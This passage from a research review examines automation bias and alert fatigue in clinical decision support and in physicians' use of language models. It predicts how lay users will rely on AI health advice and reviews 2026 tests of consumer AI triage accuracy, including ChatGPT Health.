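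AHRQ PSNet summarises a study in which investigators reviewed patients' charts for every antibiotic prescription with an overridden alert at one hospital. They found many overdoses, but only after these had reached patients and caused symptoms. The investigators also used the data to remove some useless alerts.

Repairing an alert is sometimes better than removing it. *The evidence for the effectiveness of safety alerts* describes a pharmacy alert for patients with weak kidneys that initially used the same cut-off for every drug. In 32% of cases, the patient's kidneys worked too well to justify the warning. A year after the team gave each drug its own cut-off, the figure was 0.5%. This is one of the clearest measured successes of alert maintenance, though the figures measure the alert's accuracy, not injuries to patients.

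#### Testing after updates

Override logs also omit alerts that should have appeared but didn't, because there was no override to record. Hospitals can look for these missing alerts by plotting how often each alert appears, since a sudden drop to zero suggests a rule has broken. They can also create an invented patient who should trigger a rule, and check after every upgrade that the alert still appears. Software upgrades and code changes were the most common causes in the survey, so these are sensible times to test. Both methods can miss failures, because a plot reveals little about a rule that never worked properly and an invented patient tests only the situations someone thought of.

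Some faults emerge only when software is used with real patients. Researchers ended one trial of pharmacy alerts early because the software wrongly identified some drugs as dangerous in pregnancy and some patients as pregnant. They caught the fault because they were studying the alerts closely, and a hospital that had simply switched them on might have taken longer to notice. Wright and colleagues judged hospitals' methods for preventing and detecting malfunctions inadequate.

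#### Pharmacist review

In *Detection of Drug-Related Problems through a Clinical Decision Support System*, a hospital pharmacy team reviewed alerts for 22 months and judged 56% of critical alerts and 76% of noncritical ones irrelevant. The most common reason was the software's poor performance, including rules that needed refining. During routine work, doctors accepted 52% of the pharmacists' proposals to switch drugs and 66% of those to adjust a dose. These rates are far higher than most acceptance rates for pop-up alerts, but the pharmacists had already removed the irrelevant alerts. Doctors may still have been right to decline some proposals.

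The value of this check depends on how much the pharmacist has to read. UCSF's pharmacists received more than five times as many alerts as its doctors, and the pharmacists in both overdose cases dismissed a correct warning.

#### Incident reports

Incident reports often lead to fixes, but only after something has gone wrong. AHRQ PSNet describes a hospital whose order form for phenytoin, an epilepsy drug, defaulted to three times a day. The hospital changed the default to once a day in response to an error.

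Other hospitals may not hear about such a repair. In HealthExec's *The Digital Doctor puts Healthcare’s Digitization on the Page*, Wachter says that staff tend to think an error is unique to their hospital when it is probably happening elsewhere too, and that the software's vendor may never learn of it. He supports a national centre to collect and share these reports. His book also describes doctors who suggested improvements to their EHR and were told to stop harassing the IT staff.

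Sometimes someone outside the hospital catches the error. AHRQ PSNet describes a 17-month-old girl whose weight of 25 pounds was entered in an emergency department's record as 25 kilograms, about what an eight-year-old weighs. The doctors calculated her antibiotic dose from that number and prescribed twice the right amount. A dose check that relied on the recorded weight would not have flagged the error. The girl received the first dose and went home. The next evening her mother, a medical student, noticed the wrong weight on the discharge papers and phoned the hospital.

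## Do clinicians rely on language models as they did on older systems?

Clinicians who already have the right answer abandon it about a third of the time when a language model, such as the one behind ChatGPT, gives them wrong advice. That is close to the rate for older decision support. In the most detailed recent experiment, physicians were better at telling good advice from bad than the GPs in Goddard's study were. But they usually accepted a wrong answer when it came with citations that seemed to support it.

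### From an alert to an answer

Suppose the doctor treating the woman with the urinary infection asks a language model which antibiotic to prescribe. The answer recommends a drug, explains why, and perhaps cites a guideline. It is less likely to feel like an interruption because the doctor asked for it. It also covers the whole decision, whereas the interaction alert appeared only after the doctor had chosen a drug.

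But the model may know less about the patient than the alert software does if it has no access to her record.

*When Reasoning looks like Hidden Understanding* (2026) cites research in which almost every kind of AI explanation changed how much weight clinicians gave to advice. The explanations did not necessarily help clinicians tell correct advice from incorrect advice, even though a doctor can check the reasons given.

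### The false reliance study

In *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance* (2026), Chanda, Wies and colleagues tested 46 physicians working in dermatology in 21 countries. Three were residents, and 20 had at least ten years' experience after residency. The researchers built CORA, a system that searches guidelines and a dermatology textbook, then uses a language model to answer from the passages it finds and cite them.

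Each physician answered 16 multiple-choice questions, for a total of 736 responses. They first chose an answer alone. They then saw CORA's answer, judged whether each cited passage supported it, and kept or changed their own. The researchers never told them whether CORA was right.

Accuracy rose from 70.8% to 82.6%. Of the 46 physicians, 37 improved, eight stayed the same and one got worse. The physicians corrected 110 wrong answers and changed 23 right answers to wrong ones. Like Friedman's study of diagnostic programs, this study had no comparison group that reconsidered the questions without help, so some of the changes may have come from taking a second look.

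Chanda and colleagues also measured over-reliance and under-reliance separately, using only the responses where the advice could have made a difference:

- **Relative AI reliance** is the share of right advice that physicians adopted when their first answer was wrong.
- **Relative self-reliance** is the share of right first answers that physicians kept when the advice was wrong.

Suppose a doctor first gets 11 of 16 questions right. The model is right on four of the five she missed, and she switches to its answer on three of them, so her relative AI reliance is 3/4, or 75%. The model is wrong on two of the 11 she had right, and she keeps her answer on one, so her relative self-reliance is 1/2, or 50%. The other ten questions don't count towards either measure. Her score rises from 11 to 13, even though she switched from a right answer to a wrong one on one of those two questions.

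In the study, physicians adopted correct advice in 110 of 171 cases (64.3%) and resisted wrong advice in 31 of 48 (64.6%). A physician with perfect judgment would score 100% on both measures, and one who copied every answer would score 100% on the first and 0% on the second.

Physicians gave up 17 (35%) of the 48 right answers they could have lost to wrong advice, which is close to the rough estimate of a third for Goddard's GPs. But the GPs seemed to accept advice regardless of its quality, while these physicians were much more likely to change their answer when CORA was right.

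They were also far more receptive to CORA than clinicians are to drug alerts. But most drug alerts are false and CORA was usually right, so this comparison is a poor test of whether language models cure alert fatigue. The study also could not measure omission errors because its questions were multiple-choice.

### When citations mislead

Physicians' reliance depended heavily on whether they thought at least one citation supported CORA's answer:

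| | A citation seemed to support the answer | No citation seemed to support it |
|---|---|---|
| **Adopted right advice** | 93 of 121 (76.9%) | 17 of 50 (34.0%) |
| **Resisted wrong advice** | 8 of 23 (34.8%) | 23 of 25 (92.0%) |

Physicians had good reason to pay attention to the citations. On the questions that three physicians rated, CORA was right 92.9% of the time when most of them saw support for its answer, and 65.8% of the time when they did not. But citations could still mislead, because a passage can concern the right disease or drug without containing the fact that settles the question, and physicians did not reliably notice when that fact was missing.

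The older experiments suggested that people follow wrong advice partly because they check less. That cannot be the whole explanation here, because the physicians had to rate every cited passage before giving a final answer. Lyell's students similarly opened the drug reference and still followed a false alert. But their reference was independent of the alert software, while CORA selected the passages that physicians used to judge its answer, so reading those passages was not a full check. The researchers also told physicians not to consult other sources, which they could do in a clinic if they had time.

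The citation result is less certain than the size of the gap suggests. Only 48 responses tested resistance to wrong advice, and the 95% confidence interval for the 34.8% figure is 17% to 53%. The researchers also did not randomly assign good and bad citations. Physicians rated the passages after seeing CORA's answer, so those who already found it convincing may have rated its citations more generously. An experiment that varied the answers and citations separately could show how persuasive the citations themselves are.

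### Physicians trained in AI

Physicians trained to evaluate AI output can still be misled by its mistakes. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* reports a 2025 randomised trial of 44 physicians in Pakistan. All had completed a 20-hour course on what language models can do, how to question them and how to judge their answers.

The physicians had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases, and could consult advice from ChatGPT-4o as well as conventional sources. Half received the model's advice unaltered. For the others, the researchers added errors to the advice for three cases. About 70% of participants in both groups consulted ChatGPT, according to NEJM Clinician.

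Physicians given unaltered advice averaged 84.9% for diagnostic reasoning, and those given the flawed advice averaged 73.3%. After adjustment, the difference was 14 percentage points (95% confidence interval 8.3 to 19.7). Only half of the cases contained errors, so if the errors did not affect scores on the other half, the loss on the cases with errors would be about 28 points.

Like the mammography study, this trial used good advice as the baseline rather than physicians working alone, so the gap may overstate the harm. It also had no untrained group, so it cannot show whether the course reduced that harm. The result resembles that of the e-prescribing experiment, where students followed most false alerts despite a warning to check them. The trial also shows that physicians can be misled even when consulting the software is optional.

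### Time pressure in pathology

*Stuck on Suggestions* (Rosbach, Ammeling and colleagues, 2026) provides some of the clearest evidence on time pressure, though its AI was a cell detector and not a language model. Twenty-eight pathology staff, nearly all pathologists, estimated the percentage of tumour cells in 20 tissue images, first alone and then, at least two weeks later, with the AI's estimate. In each round, they had a ten-second countdown for half of the images.

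The researchers counted an estimate as correct if it fell on the same side of 25% as the true value, because one kind of DNA test needs at least that share of tumour cells. In 38 of the 560 AI-assisted estimates (7%), participants changed a correct estimate to an incorrect one in line with the AI's, while in only 29 they changed an incorrect estimate to a correct one. Their estimates still moved closer to the true percentages on average, so a tool can improve average accuracy while making some treatment-relevant decisions worse. Some of the 38 changes may have been due to chance, because people's estimates vary and nobody repeated the task without AI.

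There were 19 of these errors both with and without time pressure, but time pressure increased their average distance from the true value from 19.4 to 27.8 percentage points.

Rosbach and colleagues also measured anchoring, the tendency to stay too close to a number one has been given. The basic measure is the weight of advice:

weight of advice = (final estimate − first estimate) ÷ (AI's estimate − first estimate)

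If a pathologist first estimates 20%, the AI suggests 40% and the final estimate is 30%, the pathologist has moved 10 of the 20 points toward the AI's number, so the weight is 0.5. A weight of 0 means ignoring the AI, and 1 means adopting its number. Using a version of this measure that always stays between 0 and 1, the researchers found an average weight of 0.48 without the countdown and 0.54 with it.

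The earlier clinical experiments had not shown that workload increases automation bias. This experiment suggests that time pressure makes clinicians rely on AI somewhat more, although a countdown on each image differs from a long queue of patients. More experienced participants relied on the AI less, as in most of the older studies.

### Physicians who resisted wrong advice

One large experiment appears to contradict these findings. Xu, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Explainable AI as a Double-Edged Sword in Dermatology*, asked 153 primary care physicians to diagnose skin conditions from photographs. The AI gave its prediction either alone or with a heatmap, similar images, or a written explanation from a language model. Wrong predictions barely changed the physicians' accuracy in any of these formats. Medical students who did the same task relied on the AI more.

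Xu suggests in Columbia DBMI's *The Persuasively Misinformed Patient* that experts can test an explanation against what they already know. This is plausible, but most physicians in the study would have had no correct answer for the AI to overturn, because their first-choice diagnosis was right only 11.5% of the time without AI and each saw an average of only two or three wrong predictions. The physicians in Chanda's study started at 70.8%, so it was a better test of whether bad advice makes physicians abandon correct answers.

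Adding written explanations to the prediction did not help the primary care physicians much either. Their first-choice accuracy rose by 17.7 points with the explanations, about eight points less than with the prediction alone, though the difference was not statistically significant.

Whether the physician or the AI answers first may matter more. Xu and colleagues called physicians deferential if they were right only on cases where the AI was right. When the AI gave written explanations, the share of deferential physicians was 19 percentage points higher if the AI answered first than if the physicians did. However, physicians who could not diagnose the other cases would also count as deferential, and the order made no difference to final accuracy. Answering first also doesn't fully protect against wrong advice. Physicians in Chanda's study answered first and still gave up a third of the correct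 answers that wrong advice contradicted.

### Is it rational to follow a better model?

If a model is right more often than the physician, following it may be good judgment rather than bias. The counts in the false reliance study support this objection. They imply that CORA was right in 644 of 736 responses (87.5%), so physicians would have scored higher than their own 82.6% by copying every answer. In the 219 cases where exactly one of CORA's answer and the physician's first answer was right, CORA was right in 171. Even among the subset of these cases where no citation seemed to support CORA's answer, CORA was right in 50 and the physician in 25.

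These physicians therefore made more errors from under-reliance than from over-reliance. They rejected correct advice 61 times and abandoned a correct answer after wrong advice 17 times.

An earlier trial supports the same conclusion. In *Large Language Model Influence on Diagnostic Reasoning*, Goh, Gallo and colleagues (2024) randomly assigned 50 physicians to use conventional resources with or without a language model. *Perspectives on the Limits and Clinical Alignment of Medical AI* reports median scores of 76% with the model and 74% without it, not a significant difference. The model alone scored 16 points higher than the physicians who did not use it.

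In a 2026 *JAMA* essay, *Will Autonomous AI Exceed AI-Aided Physicians as the Best Medical Care?*, the bioethicist Ezekiel Emanuel and three co-authors argue that once AI is consistently better than physicians at a task, asking physicians to correct it will probably make care worse. Their main evidence, described in Medical Economics' *When will human physicians start dragging down AI in health care?* (2026), is a 2024 meta-analysis of 106 experiments, at least 20 of them in medicine. Adding AI helped when people were better than the AI alone, but adding people lowered performance when the AI was better. One co-author invests in OpenAI and another runs an AI health company, which is a reason to examine the argument closely but does not refute it.

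John Whyte, chief executive of the American Medical Association, told Axios in *Doctors argue their role in the age of AI* (2026) that physicians have to be in the loop as AI stands today. But a physician who reviews a model's output improves its accuracy only if they correct more errors than they introduce.

Physicians could, in principle, do better than copying the AI's answers. If Chanda's participants had accepted all the right advice and resisted all the wrong advice, they would have scored 94%, while CORA scored 87.5%. The meta-analysis suggests that people rarely outperform an AI that is more accurate than they are, but better ways of presenting advice might help.

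Copying the model also makes sense only if the physician knows that it is better at the task. Chanda and colleagues used only questions for which CORA's search had found enough evidence, fewer than half of the original pool. In the pathology experiment, the AI was highly accurate on only about half of the images. Participants still moved towards its estimates when those were worse than their own, though less strongly. Always following the AI would have worked well with CORA but badly on many of the pathology images.

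A hospital that has physicians review a model's answers is counting on them to catch its mistakes. Even where deferring to the model is the best policy, if physicians nearly always agree with it because it is usually right, their approval adds little protection when it is wrong. The earlier approvals at UCSF similarly gave the nurse false reassurance about the dose.

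## What does the clinical record predict about lay users?

People without medical training will probably accept wrong advice from an AI assistant more often than clinicians do, and fewer people will be able to catch the resulting mistakes. Alert fatigue is harder to predict, because an assistant gives few warnings but tends to repeat them. These predictions are inferences from evidence about clinicians, and later sections compare them with studies of lay users.

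### How the two settings differ

| Feature | Clinician with decision support | Lay person with an AI assistant | Likely effect on lay over-reliance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Knowledge to verify advice | Medical training | Usually little | Increases it |
| Who starts the exchange | Often the software, with an alert | The person, with a question | Increases it |
| Volume of warnings | Thousands a year | Few, but repetitive | Uncertain |
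| Time pressure | Often high | Usually low | Reduces it |
| Feedback on errors | Some, from patients and colleagues | Very little | Probably increases it |
| Later checks by others | Pharmacists and nurses | None, unless the person arranges them | Little, but mistakes travel further |
| Personal stake | Professional responsibility | The person's own health | Probably reduces it |

Knowledge is probably the most important difference between clinicians and lay users, though it protects people less than one might expect. Hedman, Kosuta and colleagues (2025), in *Diagnostic accuracy of otitis media with and without a fictitious AI support*, had 259 Swedish primary care physicians and medical students diagnose 21 photographs of children's eardrums, first alone and then with advice they believed came from an AI. The researchers had made up the advice, which was wrong for three photographs. On those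 three, accuracy fell from 35% to 17% among students and from 56% to 36% among physicians with at least 11 years' experience. Both groups lost about the same number of percentage points, so the experienced physicians remained more accurate mainly because of their higher accuracy before the advice.

Overall, participants dropped 174 of the 322 correct first answers (54%) that the AI contradicted. Some of this was inconsistency, since they also dropped 9% of the correct answers that the AI agreed with. A lay person often has no first answer and may adopt whatever the assistant suggests.

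Lay users who ask an AI health tool a question want the answer, whereas an alert interrupts a clinician who is trying to do something else. In *Experiences of Alert Fatigue and Its Contributing Factors in Hospitals*, one participant described opening a patient's chart "with a very specific goal" and having no interest in an alert about another matter. Lay users will therefore probably dismiss less advice than clinicians do, whether it is right or wrong. But they also have to give the tool the facts, and may leave out an important one because they don't know it matters.

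Lay users are unlikely to be overloaded with warnings, but repetition can be a problem even when warnings are few. In the study by Ancker and colleagues, about a quarter of the reminders and a third of the drug alerts repeated an earlier one for the same patient in the same year. With a standard disclaimer, by contrast, every appearance after the first is a repeat.

Lay users usually have more time than clinicians, although someone with chest pain at night may not. It is unclear whether extra time reduces overreliance. Time pressure increased reliance on AI in the pathology experiment, but Rosbach and colleagues also cite a study in which people relied on automation less when time was short. Extra time is also useful only to someone who has a good source to check and can understand it.

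People get little feedback on health advice at home because many minor illnesses clear up whatever they do. Someone who follows bad advice about a rash and recovers will probably conclude that the advice was good. When people do see results, their trust can rise or fall. In one study of share price forecasts, participants learned over repeated trials that an algorithm with 70% accuracy was better than they were, and quickly adopted it. *Decision-making efficiency with aided information* describes the opposite reaction, in which people expect automation to be perfect and overreact to the errors they notice. A lay person who never finds out about an error has no reason to lose trust.

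The best reason to expect lay users to be careful is that their own health is at stake. Accountability made people more careful in some of the earlier experiments, and a personal stake may have a similar effect. But it doesn't give users the medical knowledge to judge an answer, and it may not always lead them to check one. *Artificial intelligence, bias and clinical safety* reports that automation bias is said to be strongest when a machine advises that a case is normal. Someone who has found a lump and hopes it is harmless may be especially willing to accept a reassuring answer without checking it.

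### The theory of technology dominance

The theory of technology dominance predicts that the least knowledgeable users will be the most easily misled. Arnold and Sutton proposed it in 1998, partly to explain why professional firms had largely abandoned the expert systems they had promoted a decade earlier. *An Extension of the Theory of Technology Dominance* (Sutton, Arnold and Holt, 2022) updates the theory.

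According to the theory, inexperienced people rely on the system more than experienced people do. Experienced people rely on it mainly when the task is hard, and more so if they know the system and its reasoning resembles what they would expect from an expert.

The theory predicts that relying on a system improves decisions when the user and the system have similar expertise. It also predicts that when the system is far more expert than the user, the risk of a bad decision rises as the user's expertise falls, because novices may enter poor information and can't tell whether the output is reasonable. They also put more effort into operating the system than into the decision itself.

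Sutton and his co-authors cite supporting studies from several professions. In a study of bankruptcy specialists, a system's advice made novices' judgments more biased, while experts used it to correct their usual biases. In another study, novices looked for weaknesses in a company's internal controls. Those whose software guided them closely made more omission errors than those who had to explore on their own.

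The theory was built for professionals, and its typical novice is a junior auditor with some relevant training and a supervisor. Most lay people know less about medicine than a junior auditor knows about auditing, so applying the theory to them extends it beyond its original scope. The theory also compares novices with experts, so a lay person could use an assistant less well than a doctor would and still make better decisions than they would have made alone.

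An experiment in education shows both effects. Chen, Li and colleagues (2025), in *AI Knows Best?*, asked 47 trained tutors and 48 untrained people recruited online to judge whether a tutor had praised a student effectively. The AI was right 80% of the time. When it was wrong, the untrained group gave the wrong answer about 80% of the time and the tutors about 70%. Without AI, both groups got just over half of such questions wrong. With AI, the untrained group was still more accurate overall (about 75% versus 72%) because the tutors more often rejected correct advice.

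However, the tutors were no more accurate than the untrained participants when both worked alone. The groups may have differed in confidence instead, so *The Differential Effects of AI Abstention on Advice Acceptance* (2026) measures expertise by how expert people feel. By that measure, a person who has managed diabetes for twenty years, or spent an evening reading about a symptom, may behave more like an expert than a novice.

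Knowing little about AI is also different from knowing little about medicine. In a national security experiment, *Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (2023) found that people with the least familiarity with AI had a 19% chance of switching their answer after AI advice. That chance rose to a peak of 29% with more familiarity, then fell to 22% among the most familiar. If health questions follow the same pattern, complete newcomers to AI may be less likely to switch their answers than people who have used it a little.

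### Will lay people distrust the machine instead?

Lay people might instead reject an assistant's advice because it comes from a machine. Reis, Reis and Kunde (2024), in *Influence of believed AI involvement on the perception of digital medical advice*, showed 2,280 people the same answers to health questions but varied the stated source. People rated an answer as less reliable when they thought it came from an AI chatbot rather than a doctor. In the second of two experiments, they were also less willing to follow it. The effect remained when people were told that a doctor had revised the AI's answer. A physician had checked all the answers for accuracy, so people who acted on this distrust would be rejecting good advice.

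Other research supports this. Rosbach and colleagues cite evidence that people move only about 30% of the way from their own estimate towards outside advice. In *Trust and verification in AI-enabled physician chatbots for chronic disease management*, 23 respondents wrote that chatbots should never replace a professional diagnosis.

But the labels in the experiments by Reis and colleagues had small effects, around 0.3 standard deviations. Participants read about someone else's problem and could not ask a follow-up question. Distrust evidently did not stop people from being curious about the service. When offered a link to it, 18.5% of those who thought it was an AI saved the link, compared with 19.3% of those who thought it was a doctor.

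Sutton and colleagues argue that people in studies of algorithm aversion often have to choose between a machine and a human, whereas their own theory concerns people who already have a machine to work with. They cite experiments in which most people, but not experienced professionals, preferred an algorithm's advice, and others in which aversion faded once people could interact with the algorithm. Chatbots are interactive, and a person using one at midnight may have no doctor to compare it with.

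People who strongly distrust AI can also avoid asking it about their health. Distrust may therefore affect who uses an assistant more than what users do with its answers. Even among users, a stated opinion is weak evidence of behaviour, as Skitka's experiment showed. *The trust in AI-generated health advice (TAIGHA) scale and short version (TAIGHA-S)* cites an MIT study in which people trusted AI medical advice even when it was wrong.

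### Six predictions

These predictions concern people who choose to ask an assistant about their health.

1. **Lay people accept wrong advice more often than clinicians do.** When AI contradicted their right answers, the physicians tested by Chanda and colleagues gave up about a third of them, and the physicians and students tested by Hedman and colleagues about half. People with less knowledge should give up more. The prediction is wrong if lay people who start with the right answer keep it at least as often as clinicians who see the same wrong advice.

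2. **They miss dangers that the assistant does not raise.** The medical students tested by Lyell and colleagues missed more dangerous drugs when the software failed to flag them than when they had no software. To refute the prediction, a study would have to show that people with an incomplete answer find the missing danger as often as people who research the question without an assistant. The gap may be small, because many lay people would not find a drug interaction either way.

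3. **They stop reading repeated disclaimers.** Clinicians accepted fewer reminders when more of them were repeats, though the clinical evidence for desensitisation is mixed. Research on computer security warnings is more consistent. *Revisiting the Design Agenda for Privacy Notices and Security Warnings* (2023) describes a brain-imaging study in which people's response to a warning weakened from the second showing and kept falling with each repeat. Changing the warning's appearance counteracted this. *Safety Nudges* (2026), a study of warnings for chatbot users, recommends limiting redundant ones, and *To Rely or Not to Rely?* (2024) suggests that disclaimers may work best on new users and in short exchanges. If regular users notice and act on the hundredth disclaimer as often as the first, the prediction fails.

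4. **Frequent over-triage weakens their response to urgent advice.** *Wearable Electronic Monitoring of Vital Signs in Hospitalised Adults* reviewed 48 studies of alerts from monitors worn by patients, and 30 found mainly negative effects. Frequent false alerts led staff to ignore alarms, including some that could have signalled a deteriorating patient. An assistant will send any one person to hospital far less often than a monitor sounds, but each needless trip costs hours and perhaps money, so people may lose patience after only a few. The prediction is wrong if people who have had several needless urgent recommendations respond to the next one as readily as people who have had none.

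5. **They check less as the assistant becomes more accurate.** *Automation-Induced Complacency Potential* cites an experiment in which people detected more failures when automation was less reliable, though still fewer than when they did the task manually. Lay people may respond less to accuracy, because they can't easily observe it, and more to a product's reputation or confident prose. Evidence against the prediction would be that users who move to a more accurate assistant check its answers just as often as before.

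6. **Other people catch fewer of the errors.** *On-ward participation of a hospital pharmacist in a Dutch intensive care unit* found that prescribing errors fell from 190.5 to 62.5 per 1,000 monitored patient-days after a pharmacist joined the ward team. It was a before-and-after study, and the fall in errors that harmed patients, from 4.0 to 1.0, could have been due to chance. A person at home has no equivalent. In *Patient and Family Perspectives on Generative AI Tools in Rare Diseases*, 90 of 115 respondents had not discussed information from AI with a health professional. The prediction fails if relatives, pharmacists and doctors intercept as large a share of lay users' mistakes as hospital staff do of clinicians'. They may catch some, since many drugs require a prescription.

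### How the effects combine

An illustrative calculation shows how error rates, acceptance and later checks work together. Here, a harm-prone error is a wrong answer that the user accepts and nobody catches afterwards:

harm-prone errors per 1,000 answers = 1,000 × error rate × share of wrong answers accepted × share not caught later

| Illustrative case | Error rate | Wrong answers accepted | Not caught later | Harm-prone errors per 1,000 answers |
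|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clinician | 5% | 35% | 50% | 8.75 |
| Lay person, same assistant | 5% | 70% | 90% | 31.5 |
| Lay person, more accurate assistant | 1% | 90% | 90% | 8.1 |

Chanda and colleagues measured the 35%. The other inputs are invented, and the next section covers measured error rates.

In the first case, the assistant gives 50 wrong answers, the clinician accepts 17.5 of them, and colleagues catch half of those, leaving 8.75 errors that could cause harm. In the second, the lay person accepts 35 of the same 50 and others catch 3.5, leaving 31.5. The same assistant therefore leads to 3.6 times as many potentially harmful errors when a lay person uses it.

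In the third case, the lay person has become less vigilant and accepts 90% of wrong answers. But the assistant gives 10 wrong answers instead of 50, so harm-prone errors still fall by about three-quarters. Better accuracy can outweigh lost vigilance because people can lose only so much vigilance. In the second case, 63% of wrong answers already get through (70% × 90%), and that share can't rise above 100%. Any error rate below 3.15% would therefore produce fewer harm-prone errors than in the second case, even if users accepted every wrong answer and nobody caught the mistakes.

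Clinicians have more vigilance to lose than lay users because they catch more of a tool's wrong answers. Only 17.5% of wrong answers get past a clinician, so a tool's error rate would have to fall from 5% to below 0.875% to guarantee an improvement even if the clinician stopped catching errors altogether.

*Counting the Bandages* (2026), a mathematical model of people who check AI's work, shows how they could entirely offset an improvement in its accuracy by checking less. In the model, workers weigh the time spent checking against the consequences of missing an error. As the AI improves, a worker who judges its error rate correctly checks less, and the number of missed errors stays the same. Once errors are so rare that checking is no longer worthwhile, the worker stops, and further improvement does reduce missed errors.

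In the model, workers who overestimate the AI stop checking too soon. In one example, they seem to save about 12 minutes per task but lose 33.5 minutes once the extra errors are counted. The model also predicts that people miss fewer errors when answers are easier to verify. But it describes workers who can check the AI's answers, and many lay people can do little checking. For them, an improvement in accuracy is less likely to be offset by less checking, but easier verification may help only if they can understand the evidence.

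The calculation leaves out how serious each error is. A more accurate assistant might mostly stop making trivial mistakes but still make dangerous ones, and its remaining errors might be harder to spot. The calculation also leaves out any change in how many questions people ask. If they trusted the better assistant enough to ask it four times as many, the total would be 32.4 harm-prone errors, slightly more than with the worse one.

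Its largest omission is the benefit of correct advice. In the second case, the assistant gives 950 right answers. If the lay person accepts 70% of these too, they accept 665 right answers and 35 wrong ones. A warning that halved their acceptance of all advice would stop them from accepting 17.5 wrong answers and 332.5 right ones. The warning could still be worthwhile if the wrong answers concerned chest pain and the right ones concerned sleep habits. Many of the right answers would also change nothing, because the person would have done the same anyway. To find out whether an assistant helps, researchers have to compare its users with similar people who searched the web, asked a relative or waited.

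## How often is consumer AI health advice wrong?

In tests from 2026, AI systems made serious errors in from about 3% of medical cases to more than half of emergencies. Much of this range arises because researchers chose different cases, asked for answers in different forms and counted different things as errors. Nearly all the tests used written cases with no human user, so they measure the quality of the advice and not what people do with it.

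### The ChatGPT Health triage test

The highest figure comes from a test of ChatGPT's health space in the week it launched. For *ChatGPT Health performance in a structured test of triage recommendations*, Ramaswamy, Tyagi and colleagues (2026) wrote 30 medical scenarios in two versions each, one with only symptoms and history and one that added findings such as test results and vital signs. They then varied each of the 60 versions in 16 ways, by changing the patient's race and sex, adding a remark from a friend or relative, or mentioning an obstacle such as a lack of insurance. They collected 960 responses from 9 to 11 January 2026.

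The prompt made ChatGPT Health choose one of four levels of urgency for each vignette. Three physicians had already used clinical guidelines to set the right level. The table shows the results for the half of the vignettes where they accepted only one level.

| Right level of care | Vignettes | Responses | Correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Monitor at home | 8 | 128 | 35.2% |
| See a doctor within weeks | 8 | 128 | 93.0% |
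| See a doctor within 24–48 hours | 10 | 160 | 76.9% |
| Go to the emergency department now | 4 | 64 | 48.4% |

ChatGPT Health under-triaged emergencies in 33 of 64 responses (51.6%), each time by recommending a doctor's visit within 24 to 48 hours. For patients who could have stayed at home, it over-triaged in 83 of 128 responses (64.8%), usually by suggesting a scheduled visit and never by sending them to an emergency department. Over-triage is less dangerous, though it may make people slower to act on urgent advice later.

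The emergency figure rests on only two conditions. ChatGPT Health under-triaged a severe asthma attack in 28 of 32 responses, but diabetic ketoacidosis, a dangerous build-up of acid in the blood, in only five of 32. The researchers also tested four textbook emergencies, including stroke and meningitis, and ChatGPT Health did not under-triage them in any of 128 responses. Pooling all six conditions would give a rate of 17%, so the result depends heavily on which emergencies the researchers chose.

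The asthma answers are still worrying. In one, ChatGPT Health identified the patient's slightly raised carbon dioxide as an early sign of inadequate breathing but discounted it, partly because the patient could still speak in full sentences.

Adding test results and examination findings improved the advice for mild illness but not for emergencies. Over-triage of patients who could stay at home fell from 95.3% to 34.4%. Under-triage of emergencies was 46.9% without the findings and 56.2% with them, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Connected medical records might therefore spare some people a needless visit without helping the assistant recognize emergencies.

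A remark from a friend or relative could also change ChatGPT Health's recommendation. In the vignettes where the physicians accepted two neighbouring levels of urgency, the recommendation shifted in 13.3% of responses to prompts with such a remark, compared with 3.3% of responses to prompts without one. The researchers emphasise shifts towards less urgent care after someone played the symptoms down. But only 21 of the 40 shifts were towards less urgent care, and some of the remarks were false alarms. Of the 32 shifts that followed a remark, 30 stayed within the range the physicians accepted. Where only one level was right, the remarks had no significant effect. The results are good evidence that other people's opinions influence borderline advice, but they do little to show that this influence makes the advice dangerous.

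ChatGPT Health's crisis banner, which links to a suicide helpline, was also unreliable. It appeared in all 16 responses to one patient with suicidal thoughts, but in none of the 16 when the same patient's message included normal laboratory results. Only four of the 14 vignettes about suicidal thoughts ever triggered it. It appeared more reliably for a patient who had not identified a method than for patients who had, although identifying a method usually signals greater danger.

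An OpenAI spokesperson said the study did not reflect how people typically use ChatGPT Health and that the company continuously updates the model, according to Pulse, a British publication for GPs. The results are for the January version, which ran on a small model, GPT-5 mini, and they predate the wider release in July. Mount Sinai, the New York health system behind the study, says in *Research Identifies Blind Spots in AI Medical Triage* (2026) that the team plans to test updated versions and extend the research to children's care, medication safety and languages other than English.

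### Did the answer format cause the errors?

OpenAI's objection has some experimental support. The prompt in the Mount Sinai test required the model to answer with a letter from A to D, use only the information in the message, and ask no clarifying questions. Fraile Navarro, Sheng and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluation format, not only model capability, shapes measured triage failure*, tested how much these rules affect the results.

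In their first experiment, reported in March, the researchers gave 17 scenarios to five models, including GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.6. The models chose the right level 63.6% of the time under exam-style rules and 70.1% of the time when they answered natural, patient-style messages in their own words. The gap between formats was much larger in an asthma case that the researchers ran 25 times in each format. When the models had to pick a letter, GPT-5.2 recommended emergency care four times, Gemini 3 Flash six times and Gemini 3.1 Pro never. In free text, all three recommended it every time. The two Claude models were right every time in both formats.

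But the researchers had used AI to write these scenarios, and the natural messages differed from the exam-style prompts in several ways at once. When they later repeated the work with the 60 original vignettes and six models, changing the wording and the answer format separately, the overall gain disappeared.

| Wording of the case | Form of the answer | Acceptable answers, all 60 vignettes | Emergencies under-triaged |
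|---|---|---|---|
| Original | Letter | 81.8% | 16.7% |
| Original | Free text | 80.6% | 35.4% |
| Patient-style | Free text | 78.7% | 50.0% |
| Patient-style | Letter | 84.4% | 20.8% |

In this experiment, the models scored better when they had to answer with a letter than when they answered in free text, partly because of how the researchers scored the free text. For the patient with symptoms of ketoacidosis, the models' typical advice was to check glucose and ketones immediately, see a doctor the same day, and go to the emergency department if the readings were high. The two AI judges scored only the main recommendation, so they often counted this advice as under-triage. About 60% of all free-text answers made emergency care depend on something the patient had to check or report.

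Such an answer may be good advice for someone who owns a ketone meter and follows the instructions, but it is riskier for someone who remembers only that they should see a doctor today. A test that ends after one message cannot measure which of these outcomes occurs.

After the second experiment, Fraile Navarro and colleagues dropped their general claim that natural conversation improves the models' performance. They acknowledge that they did not test ChatGPT Health, which was unavailable in their region, and that they ran only one of the 16 variants of each vignette. Because the models generated a new answer for each format, the researchers cannot fully separate a change in the advice from a change in how it was scored.

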